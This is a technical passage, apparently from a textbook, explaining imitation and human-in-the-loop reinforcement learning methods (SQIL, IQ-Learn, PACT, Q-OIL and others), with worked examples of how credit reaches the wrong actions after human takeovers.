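Behaviour cloning's loss contains no term for the verge, so a tabular policy would leave both actions equally likely there. A neural network would probably go straight, as it learned to do in the most similar demonstrated state. Under SQIL's rule, the turn has the higher value because it leads to the lane, so the agent returns to the demonstrated path. No person has to label the verge, but the agent must have turned there at least once so that its buffer contains the transition back to the lane.

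SQIL's reward for copying shrinks as the agent improves, because the agent's own driving in the lane enters the buffer with a reward of 0. With equal batches, the average reward for going straight in the lane can fall no lower than ½. At ½, all four values are halved, so their ranking stays the same.

Reddy and colleagues tested a similar situation in a car-racing game with image inputs. In the demonstrations, the car started facing along the track, but the agent started at a right angle to it. SQIL learned to turn through the grass, rejoin the road and continue like the expert, with an average score of 375 against the expert's 480. Behaviour cloning tended to drive straight into the grass and scored −45. From the usual starting position, the two methods did equally well.

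### Behaviour cloning with a penalty

SQIL's two rewards look arbitrary, but Reddy and colleagues derived nearly the same method from behaviour cloning. They start with a policy that depends only on Q-values:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The sum is over all actions. This V(s) is a soft maximum, which is close to the highest Q-value when that value is well above the others. Behaviour cloning minimises −log π(a_h|s), which equals V(s) − Q(s, a_h). Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves this loss unchanged. Cloning therefore determines the differences between Q-values within a state but not their overall level, and in unfamiliar states the values can be anything.

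The Bellman equation supplies the missing constraint. Rearranged, it gives the reward that the Q-values imply for a transition:

R = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Reddy and colleagues add a penalty λR² for every recorded transition, whether it came from the person or the agent. This is the squared Bellman error with a reward of zero. On a human transition, the cloning loss plus the penalty equals

λR² − R + V(s) − γV(s′)

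Completing the square turns the first two terms into λ(R − 1/(2λ))² minus a constant. The loss therefore pulls the implied reward towards 1/(2λ) on human transitions. On the agent's transitions, only the penalty applies, and it pulls the implied reward towards 0. If λ is ½, these targets are +1 and 0, the two rewards SQIL uses. If γ is 1, the remaining terms cancel along each demonstration except for the value of its first state, which SQIL leaves out.

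Reddy and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and measured success rates in the game Lunar Lander. They also started the agent in a position that never appeared in the demonstrations.

| Method | Familiar start | Unfamiliar start |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| SQIL | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SQIL with demonstrations only | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| SQIL with γ at 0 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
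| SQIL with data from random actions | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Behaviour cloning with the penalty | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The results from the unfamiliar start are strong evidence that the agent needs both its own experience and backups to return to familiar states. From the familiar start, behaviour cloning did slightly better than SQIL. The figures are the best over any 100 consecutive episodes in training, so they overstate what each method would achieve at a fixed stopping point.

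### What happens when the episode ends

The circular track has no end, but in a task that ends at a goal, SQIL's rewards can make the agent turn back at the exit, as praise did in the corridor from A to E. Suppose a person demonstrates walking through the corridor and out. Because the agent's own steps from D to E count as 0, SQIL's reward for that step shrinks, which lowers the value of going back and forth between D and E. But even for an agent that does nothing else, this value falls only to about 1.35 with γ at 0.9, still above the value of 1 for leaving.

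Reddy and colleagues saw no such problem in their experiments, which included tasks where ending the episode is bad, such as walking without falling, and tasks where success requires ending it, such as landing. A possible explanation is that going back over demonstrated steps is harder for a lander than for an agent in a corridor.

The difficulty arises because a backup needs a value for whatever follows the last step. In theory, an episode ends in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and most methods give that state a value of 0. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this choice can determine what the agent learns. As with praise and punishment, positive rewards at every step encourage the agent to prolong the episode, and negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early, even by failing.

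In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for transitions that look like the expert's. One common formula for this reward is never negative. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent follows the same route but goes back to state 1 once. With a perfectly trained classifier, the backward step earns a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's four steps still earn a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's two.

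The bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained classifier to reward a simulated hopping robot, which prolongs the episode by staying upright. The classifier used no demonstrations and gave every transition a probability of one half, so the reward was the same positive number at every step. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning.

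The positive reward had the opposite effect on two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. The agent failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, but learned quickly once Kostrikov and colleagues had the classifier learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. The agent then gets credit for ending an episode if the expert's episodes also ended. This doesn't fully solve the problem when episodes can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that only some of those endings may complete the task, so a car might get credit for crashing because the expert's drives ended on arrival.

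### Values that make the person's behaviour optimal

SQIL sets its rewards in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the person's behaviour is the best possible, and an agent that maximises this reward then behaves like the person. The usual approach has to train a new policy for every reward function it considers. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided this inner training by searching over Q-functions. They recover the reward with what they call the inverse Bellman operator:

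r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average of V(s′))

This operator calculates a reward from values, the reverse of an ordinary backup. In the track example, with the best next action in place of the soft maximum, it gives a reward of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for going straight in the lane and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for turning on the verge. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. The Q-function also determines the policy, through the same formula as in SQIL's derivation, so nothing else needs to be learned.

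Training raises the implied reward on the person's transitions and lowers it on the agent's, with a penalty on large rewards. This pushes the agent to match how often each state-action pair occurs in the person's behaviour, with later steps counting less because of the discount. Suppose the person spends 30% of the time driving straight in the left lane and the agent spends 10%. The implied reward for driving straight there rises, so the agent does it more. If the agent spends 5% of its time on the verge, where the person never went, the implied reward there falls. Apart from a bonus for keeping actions varied, these pressures cancel out only when the frequencies match. Behaviour cloning compares actions only in states the person visited, so it doesn't penalise time spent on the verge.

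With one demonstration per robot, IQ-Learn reached at least 92% of the expert's score on each of five simulated robots. On the humanoid robot, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. In three Atari games with 20 demonstrations, it scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods such as SQIL, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

Matching behaviour doesn't reveal what the person wanted. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding any number to all the Q-values of a state, even a different number for each state, leaves the main part of IQ-Learn's objective unchanged. Each choice of numbers implies different rewards for the same policy, and only the penalty on large rewards selects one of them. On the hopping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues warn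 that the recovered rewards depend on how the environment responds to actions and may not carry over to another environment.

IQ-Learn also handles the ends of episodes badly. In practice it applies the penalty to the agent's transitions as well as the expert's. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) showed in *LS-IQ* that this makes it equivalent to reinforcement learning with a fixed positive reward (for example +1) for the expert's transitions and a fixed negative reward (for example −1) for the agent's. IQ-Learn gives the end of every episode a value of 0, so an agent that expects −1 at each step can gain by ending the episode early. In a small test, a moving point had to reach a target, and entering a red area ended the episode. The expert never entered the red area, but the IQ-Learn agent failed to reach the target consistently.

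LS-IQ corrects this by treating an ending as if its last reward continued forever. With γ at 0.99, this makes an ending worth −100 in the agent's own data and +100 in the expert's. With this correction, the agent in the small test succeeded. LS-IQ also sets the value of every expert action directly to +100 and uses backups only for the agent's transitions. This resembles PVP's +1 label, which is also a target for the whole value. Al-Hafez and colleagues could justify setting the expert values directly only by intuition, but it clearly improved performance. *RAPID* (2025), which used LS-IQ to train fast-flying drones, notes that backups from endings, such as goals and collisions, often make training unstable.

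### A reward taken from a cloned policy

Methods that learn a reward and a policy together can lose what behaviour cloning had already taught the agent. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, avoid this by calculating the reward from a cloned policy, so that the policy is optimal for that reward from the start. The reward is

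r(s, a) = α(log π(a|s) − log p(a|s))

where π is the cloned policy, p gives every action the same probability, and α is a scale factor. With two actions, a cloned policy that is 90% sure of the human action gives it a reward of 0.59 and the other action −1.61, if α is 1. Scherer and colleagues use a network whose predictions return to p in unfamiliar states, where the reward is therefore 0. The agent can earn more by going back to the demonstrations, as in SQIL.

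They used this reward to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model. At each step, a small trained policy proposed an action, and the robot carried out the average of that action and pi-0.5's. In simulation, success on a threading task rose from 14% to 92%. The method reached at least 90% success on five of six tasks and was the only one that never fell below pi-0.5's initial performance, although it made little progress on a long assembly task. On a real arm that pushed a cube along a track, it reached near-perfect success within 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes. Training pi-0.5 on 50,000 additional steps of human demonstration led to about 50% success.

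This reward also has the bias from endings, since an agent that earns positive rewards has a reason not to finish. Subtracting the largest possible reward fixes this by making every reward negative. That would be risky if failure could end episodes, but in these simulated tasks only success ended them.

### Avoiding what nobody has tried

A critic that is pessimistic about untried actions can also keep an agent close to a person. If the data comes from the person, and the critic gives low values to everything missing from it, then the actions with the highest values are the person's own. CQL, the offline method related to PVP's loss, has this kind of pessimism. In the version that Garg and colleagues compare with IQ-Learn, its penalty for a state in the human data is

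V(s) − Q(s, a_h)

where V is again the soft maximum. This is exactly the behaviour cloning loss from SQIL's derivation. If the human action and one untried action both have an estimate of 1, the penalty is 0.69. Lowering the untried action's estimate to −1 reduces the penalty to 0.13, and doing so also makes the policy more likely to copy the person.

Garg and colleagues found that when IQ-Learn trains on demonstrations without access to the environment, its loss equals CQL's with all rewards set to zero. A pessimistic critic trained on human data is therefore trained partly to copy the human, whatever the task reward. How closely it does so depends on the weight of the pessimism penalty and the size of the rewards.

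This argument fails if the data isn't mainly human. In a buffer full of the agent's own driving, the same penalty favours the agent's past actions, including its mistakes. PVP avoids this by applying its labels only to the human buffer.

Pessimism also doesn't show the agent how to return from unfamiliar states. The demonstrations on the circular track include no actions taken on the verge, so the penalty can affect the values there only through the network's generalisation. If the agent can act for itself, strong pessimism may even discourage it from making the turn that would have shown it how to get back to the lane.

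### When the agent should depart from the person

SQIL and IQ-Learn use no task reward, so they can't distinguish a person's mistakes from deliberate choices. If the person hesitates before every junction, an agent trained to match them will hesitate too. Scherer and colleagues point out this limitation in their own method. An agent needs other information, such as a task reward, to learn to behave differently.

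Even with a task reward, DQfD's margin loss can make the agent copy the person after it has found a better action. Suppose the person's route from some state reaches the goal in ten steps, and the agent has found a route that takes five. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ at 0.9, the first actions on these routes are worth 0.39 and 0.66. In a table, with equal weights and equal amounts of data for both actions, adding the margin loss changes the estimates to 0.89 for the person's action and 0.16 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the longer route. If the goal were worth 10, the estimates would be 4.4 and 6.1, and the agent would take the shortcut. In this simplified case, the agent departs from the person's action only if the alternative is worth over 1 more.

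The scale of the rewards therefore affects how closely the agent copies the person. Hester and colleagues compressed the game scores with a logarithm, which turned a reward of 10 points into 2.4 and one of 25,000 points into about 10. With these rewards, DQfD beat the person's best attempt in 14 of the 42 Atari games, while the network trained only to predict the person's actions did worse than the person in every game. But in 13 games, DQfD failed to beat even the person's worst attempt. Other experiments, on when spreading value saves data, provide strong evidence that imitation penalties can hold back a good policy.

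A task reward can also compensate for bad corrections. Jiang and colleagues replaced some of their program's corrections with random actions. ICoPro's performance held up when fewer than a quarter were random, and with half random it could still do significantly better than the program correcting it.

Another test of ICoPro used 500 corrections from real people on a simulated motorway, where the only task reward was a penalty for crashing. ICoPro learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of its drives, while an agent trained by behaviour cloning on the same corrections drove slightly slower and crashed in 41%. Training on the reward alone had never produced this fast overtaking, so the ICoPro agent was still following the people's driving style.

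A higher reward is a good reason to act differently from the person only if the reward measures what people want. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents typically reach superhuman scores by exploiting a quirk in the scoring, and their play looks very different from a person's. The best human demonstration scored 20,200, and DQfD learned to score higher.

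## When does credit reach the wrong actions?

Even when a reward measures exactly what people want, the credit for it can reach the wrong action. Suppose an agent is learning to push a plug into a socket with a robot arm and gets a reward of 1 when the plug is in. The agent tilts the plug and jams it. Five steps later a person takes over, frees the plug and pushes it in, which takes another 25 steps. Backups can carry the reward back through the person's actions to the agent's mistake. With γ at 0.98, tilting the plug then has a value of about 0.55. If the agent could never have freed the plug alone, the correct value is 0.

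The error does harm when it changes which action has the highest estimated value. Keeping the plug straight would have finished the task in 20 steps, which is worth 0.67. But if the agent has never done that, the critic's estimate for it may still be near 0, and the actor learns to tilt the plug. The person then has to rescue the agent again, and each rescue adds another success that began with a mistake.

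A one-step backup passes this credit on indirectly. The target for the agent's last step before the takeover includes the value of the action the agent would take next. The person overrode that action, so the critic has no data on where it leads. The network estimates its value from similar cases, and the most similar one is often the person's action in the same state, which ended in success. If the actor has since learned to copy the rescue, part of the credit is deserved, because the agent could now free the plug too.

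Fixed labels don't prevent credit from reaching the wrong actions. PVP assigns the overridden action a value of −1, but once the actor prefers the human action, the backup uses the human action's value instead, so the step that led into trouble gets a value of about 0.98. In RLIF, by contrast, the −1 is a reward, so backups can carry it to earlier steps.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms with demonstrations, corrections and off-policy reinforcement learning. They advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these cause the critic to overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable. In their experience, the agent improves faster when people make specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

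### When the rescuer stays

Whether the credit is misplaced depends on whether a controller that intervenes during training will still be active afterwards. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, trained simulated walking robots with a rescue controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer has marked as safe. The critic here learns the expected return of the agent and the rescue controller together. If the rescue controller stays active after training, as Daneshmand and colleagues assume, that is the right quantity to learn, and a stumble that always ends in a rescue reduces the return only slightly.

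Daneshmand and colleagues train the actor partly by imitating the rescuer's actions, but only from rescues that succeeded. The reward-based part of the update uses only the agent's own steps, and each step still gets credit for later rewards, including those collected after a rescue. They prove that this part gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the return of the agent and rescuer as a pair. During training, the robots fell 21 to 255 times less often than with PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm. They also bound the difference between the pair's return and the agent's own, and this bound shrinks as the safe region grows and the rescuer intervenes less.

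A human supervisor usually leaves when training ends. The agent then needs values that reflect what it can do alone, but a critic trained on episodes in which the supervisor rescued the agent may not have learned such values.

### Finding the mistake and lowering its value

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, an addition to HIL-SERL that is meant to locate the mistake inside a rescued episode and lower the mistake's value.

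PACT first trains a small network on 20 demonstrations of a task to estimate how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. Step t of a demonstration with T steps gets the label t/T, so the halfway point of every demonstration is labelled 0.5. The network's inputs are the changes in two camera images and in the arm's position since the episode began.

After each successful episode with a takeover, PACT runs this network over the recording. A faulty segment begins where the estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within the next four steps. It ends when the estimated progress starts to rise for three steps in a row, or on the step before the takeover if no such rise comes first.

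PACT then compares two values in the state where the person took over:

A = max(Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human action), 0)

If the critic rates the agent's action higher than the person's, PACT subtracts a share of the difference, A, from the Bellman targets in the faulty segment. The share rises from 5% on the first step to 22% halfway and 100% on the last, because later actions are more likely to have caused the takeover. For example, if the critic rates the agent's action at 0.7 and the person's at 0.5, the last target falls by 0.2 and the first by 0.01. A separate loss trains the actor to choose actions closer to the person's and further from the agent's.

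Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Inserting a block | 73% | 90% | 51.8 | 30.3 |
| Picking up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| Moving an object to a plate | 55% | 70% | 110.8 | 94.5 |
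| Moving a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 142.6 | 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 80.7 | 63.0 |

People also had to control the arm for only 32.3% of the steps on average, instead of 47.1%. On the block task, Liu and colleagues tested PACT with each of its two parts removed in turn. After 30 minutes, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% without the actor's extra loss and 60% without the corrected targets. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from correcting the targets, which changes how credit is assigned.

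In the faulty segments, the HIL-SERL critic's values were above the discounted return that each episode collected on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11, and the PACT critic's were below it, by 0.04 to 0.15. On four tasks, PACT's values were further from the recorded return than HIL-SERL's. This may not be a fault, because the recorded return includes the effect of the person's rescue, and the agent alone would probably have collected less.

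However, once the critic rates the human action at least as highly as the agent's, A is 0, and credit for success can flow back to the mistake as before. A measures a disagreement at the takeover, which may not match the size of the earlier mistake. Liu and colleagues describe it as a correction in the right direction, not an exact value for each step. The progress estimate may also fail on tasks that require moving backwards or repeating a motion, in which case PACT would lower the value of actions that were not mistakes.

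### How people take over

PACT assumes that the person's action is better than the agent's. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined how far people behave as such methods assume. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 transitions, some 40,000 of them under human control. Each action was judged using values from a separately trained reference agent.

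People took over after the value of the state had levelled off or fallen over several steps, not in response to single bad actions. Relative to the best available action, the agent's action was about as good at the moment of a takeover as at other times. RLIF's value-based supervisor compares two actions at one moment, so it is a poor model of these participants.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to intervene when the state's value has dropped far enough over the last nine steps. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of the human interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on single actions. Both raised many false alarms. Only 18% of the interventions predicted by the simulated supervisor took place, and 11% of those predicted by the single-action rule.

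The corrections were often poor. After a typical corrective action, the arm was about three times as many steps from the goal as after the best action, compared with about twice as many for demonstrations. In 30% of the takeovers, the person moved the arm further from success. The human action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

By this measure, a label that always ranks the human action first would be wrong in at least three cases out of ten. The measure may be too harsh, though, because its values come from one reference agent, and a good correction can score badly if it starts a different solution from that agent's. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and trained agents sometimes solved a task differently, for instance by grasping an object from opposite sides.

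### A bonus that doesn't spread

Because human corrections are imperfect, Q-OIL treats them as actions worth trying. It adds a small bonus b to the reward for each human step so that the agent explores similar behaviour. Peng and colleagues had already found that rewarding human steps taught the agent to seek takeovers, again because the backup passes the reward to the steps before a takeover. With b at 0.025, γ at 0.99 and a single critic, the bonuses from a 40-step takeover could add 0.82 to the value of the step before it, while reaching the goal is worth only 1.

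Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. Their targets are:

Task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Here a′ is an action from the agent's current policy, and b is 0 when the agent is in control. The actor learns from the optimistic critic, but both critics bootstrap from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. A human action therefore gets the 0.025 bonus once, and the bonus never enters the target for the previous step. As people intervene less, bonus steps make up a smaller share of the replay buffer and influence training less. The actor also has a weak behaviour cloning loss on the human actions.

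Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrate the difference on a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent must walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal and a noisy simulated expert sometimes intervenes. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the squares the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal, and the agent reached it.

They then varied the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5 on simulated robot tasks. With two critics, the success rate was stable over the whole range, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew.

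Four people trained simulated robot arms on two tasks with six methods, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. The six methods ranked in the same order when the progress-based supervisor replaced the people. On a real arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the baselines on three tasks, with almost 30% less human effort.

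The most informative comparison is between the method with the bonus and the same method without it, which Teegavarapu and colleagues both used to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two robot arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 tests with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten tests with the bonus, compared with 30% without it. With the bonus, people controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps on the first task and 11% on the second, compared with 25% and 24% without it.

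The two critics stop the bonus from spreading, but the task critic still learns from rescued episodes by ordinary backups, so the reward for success can reach the mistake that made the rescue necessary. Q-OIL and PACT therefore solve different problems, and their designs don't rule out using both. The network can also generalise some of the bonus to similar states and actions, which Teegavarapu and colleagues count as useful exploration.

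### Crediting only what the agent finished

A stricter remedy is to withhold the episode's outcome from every step before a human takeover. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this when improving a pretrained robot model from one success-or-failure label per episode. If nobody takes over, every step gets the label. Otherwise, only the agent's steps after the last takeover get it, and the person's steps serve as demonstrations.

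Under this rule, a success doesn't credit the mistake before the rescue, and a failure doesn't count against a good correction that the agent later wasted. One part of the critic learns from these labels to predict the chance of success. When the actor trains on its own successful driving, steps that raise this prediction get more weight. A second part of the critic estimates the number of steps left and favours faster progress once success is likely.

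However, the rule discards a lot. It assigns neither credit nor blame to the mistake or to any good actions before it. In Fang and colleagues' data collection, the person who took over usually finished the task, so those episodes have no agent steps after the intervention and supply no outcome label. The rule also needs an accurate record of who was in control.

On three two-armed tasks with soft objects, success rates rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 60%, 78% and 22% after the first phase of training. The best versions from later rounds reached 92%, 88% and 38%. No experiment changed the labelling rule alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from that rule.

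Other methods count the takeover as a failure. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, describes a method for training humanoid robots with a penalty of 1 for each step and 500 for a failure. After a takeover, the operator often hesitates or pulls the robot's hand back before making progress. The method applies the 500 penalty at the end of this adjustment period, so the operator's later success can't raise the value of the mistake or the hesitation. Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread into a toaster. However, the penalty also lowers the values of good steps early in the same episode, which recover only if those steps lead to success in other episodes.

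*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames only the agent's last ten actions before a takeover, which span one second. Its loss ranks each of these actions below a reference action learned from successful human experience, without changing the reference action's value. The person can also mark a state as beyond rescue, which sets its value to that of never succeeding. On a cable-routing task, removing both the reference values and these corrections cut the success rate from 95% to 47%. A fixed window is simpler than PACT's search for the faulty segment, but it also lowers the value of any good actions within that second.

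### Success that never happened

Bootstrapping can also pass back value that didn't come from any real success, when the critic overestimates an untried action. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all worth 0, and the critic's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then be about 0.15 on average. A backup that takes the maximum uses this as the state's value and passes it to earlier states. Training an actor has a similar effect, because it pushes the actor towards whichever actions the critic overrates.

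Like an offline agent, an agent under supervision can't discover the error by trying the action if a person overrides it every time.

TD3 reduces overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate in the target, at the risk of making values too low. CQL lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data. Neither is designed to correct misplaced credit. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, HIL-SERL also used the lower of two critics' estimates, but its values in the faulty segments were still too high. Both critics learn from the same rescued episodes, so they can make the same error. CQL's penalty doesn't help much either, because the agent's mistaken actions are in the data.

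Another approach is to restrict which actions the agent compares. ReF-HIL learns a score for how closely an action resembles what people did in similar states. If an action scores less than 90% as high as the reference action, ReF-HIL values it below the reference, however high the critic's estimate is. Removing this "fence" lowered success on cable routing from 95% to 77%, but raised it on a gear-assembly task from 95% to 100%, so the fence can also keep the agent from useful actions.

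In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) train the actor to imitate either its current action or a recorded one, whichever has the higher value in each state. Their critic learns from Monte Carlo returns, which avoid bootstrapping errors but spread the credit for a rescue over the whole episode.

### When an estimate raises its own target

Bootstrapping can also make values grow without limit. Suppose the critic has a single weight w, and its estimates are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 leads to state 2, and then the episode ends. There are no rewards, so both values should be 0. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.99, the target for state 1 is 1.98, so TD learning raises w. This also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target for state 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update to state 1's estimate increases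 w by 9.8%, and w passes 100 within 50 such updates.

Updates from state 2 would prevent this, since their target is 0 and they lower w faster than the other updates raise it. An agent that learns from its own complete episodes makes both kinds of update equally often. But a replay buffer filled by other policies may contain many transitions into state 2 and few out of it.

The runaway growth requires bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (estimating many values from shared weights), a combination known as the deadly triad. Using a Monte Carlo target, which would be 0 here, or a table with a separate entry for each state would stop the growth. Most of the robot methods above combine all three to reuse data and work from camera images. The combination doesn't always cause instability, but it removes the usual guarantee of stability.

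A slower-changing copy of the critic, such as PVP's, delays the growth in this example but doesn't stop it, because the copy eventually catches up. ReF-HIL instead learns a separate value for each number of remaining steps. The one-step value learns from the immediate reward, the two-step value bootstraps from the one-step value, and so on. If each value has its own weights, no estimate can raise its own target. The designer has to choose the longest horizon in advance, and rewards beyond it don't count.

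### Errors that build up over long tasks

Even when values stay finite, small errors can add up. Each backup copies the error in the next state's estimate and may add one of its own. If every backup adds 0.001 in the same direction and there is no discounting, the error after 4,096 one-step backups is about 4.1. With 64-step returns, covering the same 4,096 steps takes 64 backups, and the error is 0.064.

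Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on an artificial combination lock. The agent has to choose the right one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. They trained DQN with one-step targets and with 64-step targets, using whichever dataset suited each version better. As the lock got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster and its Q-values had large errors.

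They also trained offline agents on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely at arranging eight cubes. Larger networks, including one with 591 million weights, didn't solve the problem. The methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same source, which suggests that poor coverage of the task wasn't the cause.

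Multi-step returns helped substantially. SHARSA, a method from the same paper, generally gave the best results. It shortens both the chain of backups and the stretch of behaviour the policy has to plan at once. These experiments involved no human feedback, and their tasks were chosen to be very long. Most of the robot tasks with human supervisors last a few hundred steps at most, so accumulated bias is probably a smaller problem there than misplaced credit.

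*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon by learning only from fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. For instance, if a key matters only at a door 100 steps later, comparing the rewards within ten-step segments can't show whether to pick it up. The paper presents this result as a complement to the finding that shorter horizons help with scaling, since it identifies cases where they can't be safe.

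### What each remedy gives up

| Cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Success after a rescue credits the mistake | Lower targets in the faulty segment (PACT) | Depends on locating the segment, and stops when the critic agrees with the person |
| Success after a rescue credits the mistake | Outcome labels only after the last takeover (Fang and colleagues) | Loses the evidence from earlier steps |
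| Success after a rescue credits the mistake | A penalty around the takeover (RLIF, *ROVE*) | Can blame good steps that came before |
| A bonus for human actions spreads backwards | A second critic without the bonus (Q-OIL) | More computation, and task success still spreads |
| The critic overrates untried actions | Lower of two estimates, pessimism or a fence | Can hide actions better than the person's |
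| Estimates raise their own targets | A separate value for each horizon (ReF-HIL) | Ignores rewards beyond the longest horizon |
| Errors build up over many backups | Multi-step returns | Targets depend more on who was acting |

The last remedy, a longer return, can make the first problem worse. A one-step target for the agent's mistake uses the critic's estimate of what the agent would do next. A ten-step target that starts five steps before a takeover includes five of the person's actions, then bootstraps from a state that the person has improved. With the jammed plug, the tilt would get credit for the start of the rescue even if the critic's estimate of how badly the agent would have continued were exact. Cutting the return at the takeover avoids this, but brings back the extra backups that the longer return was meant to remove.

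## When does spreading value save training data or human effort?

Correcting misplaced credit takes extra computation, extra labels or both, so spreading value has to save more than it uses. Methods can be compared on environment steps, human labels and clock time, and a method can lower one while raising another. Environment steps are the actions that the agent or a person carries out. Human labels are the steps that a person controls, scores or compares. Clock time also includes computation and, on a real robot, resetting the scene. In MetaDrive, for example, PVP needed far fewer environment steps than TD3, but a person had to do more than a third of the driving.

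### When trajectories meet

Two trajectories that pass through the same state can share one estimate of the return from that state onward. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out how much data this saves by comparing TD with Monte Carlo estimates from the same recorded trajectories, using a table with one value per state.

In one of their examples, an online shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor sees a random version. Visitors who click all go to the same checkout page, where a few of them buy. Each sale gives a reward of 1. Monte Carlo estimates a version's value as the fraction of its own visitors who bought. TD instead multiplies the version's click rate by the checkout page's sale rate, which it estimates from everyone who clicked on any of the 100 versions.

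Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 10% of those buy. The true value of each version is then 0.01. A Monte Carlo estimate uses about ten sales and has a typical error of 0.003. TD uses about 100 clicks for each version and 1,000 sales at the shared checkout, and has a typical error of 0.001.

The pooling coefficient predicts this gain. For a starting state s and a later state s′, let C(s, s′) be the fraction of all visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. The coefficient C(s) is the average of C(s, s′) over s itself and the states that follow it. States count for more in this average if trajectories from s visit them often and if what happens next is uncertain. With enough data,

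TD's mean squared error / Monte Carlo's mean squared error = C(s)

In the shop, one eleventh of the uncertainty comes from whether visitors click and ten elevenths from whether they buy. Only visitors to a version can show how often people click on it, so C(s, s′) for the version itself is 1. At the checkout, C(s, s′) is 1/100. The weighted average is 1/11 + (10/11 × 1/100) = 0.1, so Monte Carlo would need ten times as many visitors to be as accurate as TD. If a person had to check every outcome, TD would save labels as well as environment steps.

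If each version has its own checkout page, trajectories from different versions never meet, C(s) is 1, and the two methods produce identical estimates. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the same happens with a single checkout page if the state includes which version the visitor came from. A very detailed state description can therefore remove the gain. But if the version affects who buys, leaving it out of the state makes TD's estimates wrong, however much data there is.

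### Comparing two actions

TD can save much more data when an agent compares actions, which is mainly what it needs to do. Suppose a car can pass a parked van on the left or the right. The two routes rejoin after three seconds, and the drive continues for ten minutes. A Monte Carlo comparison includes the effects of all the chance events in those ten minutes. TD uses the same estimate for the rest of the drive after either choice, so any error in that estimate cancels when the agent compares the two routes.

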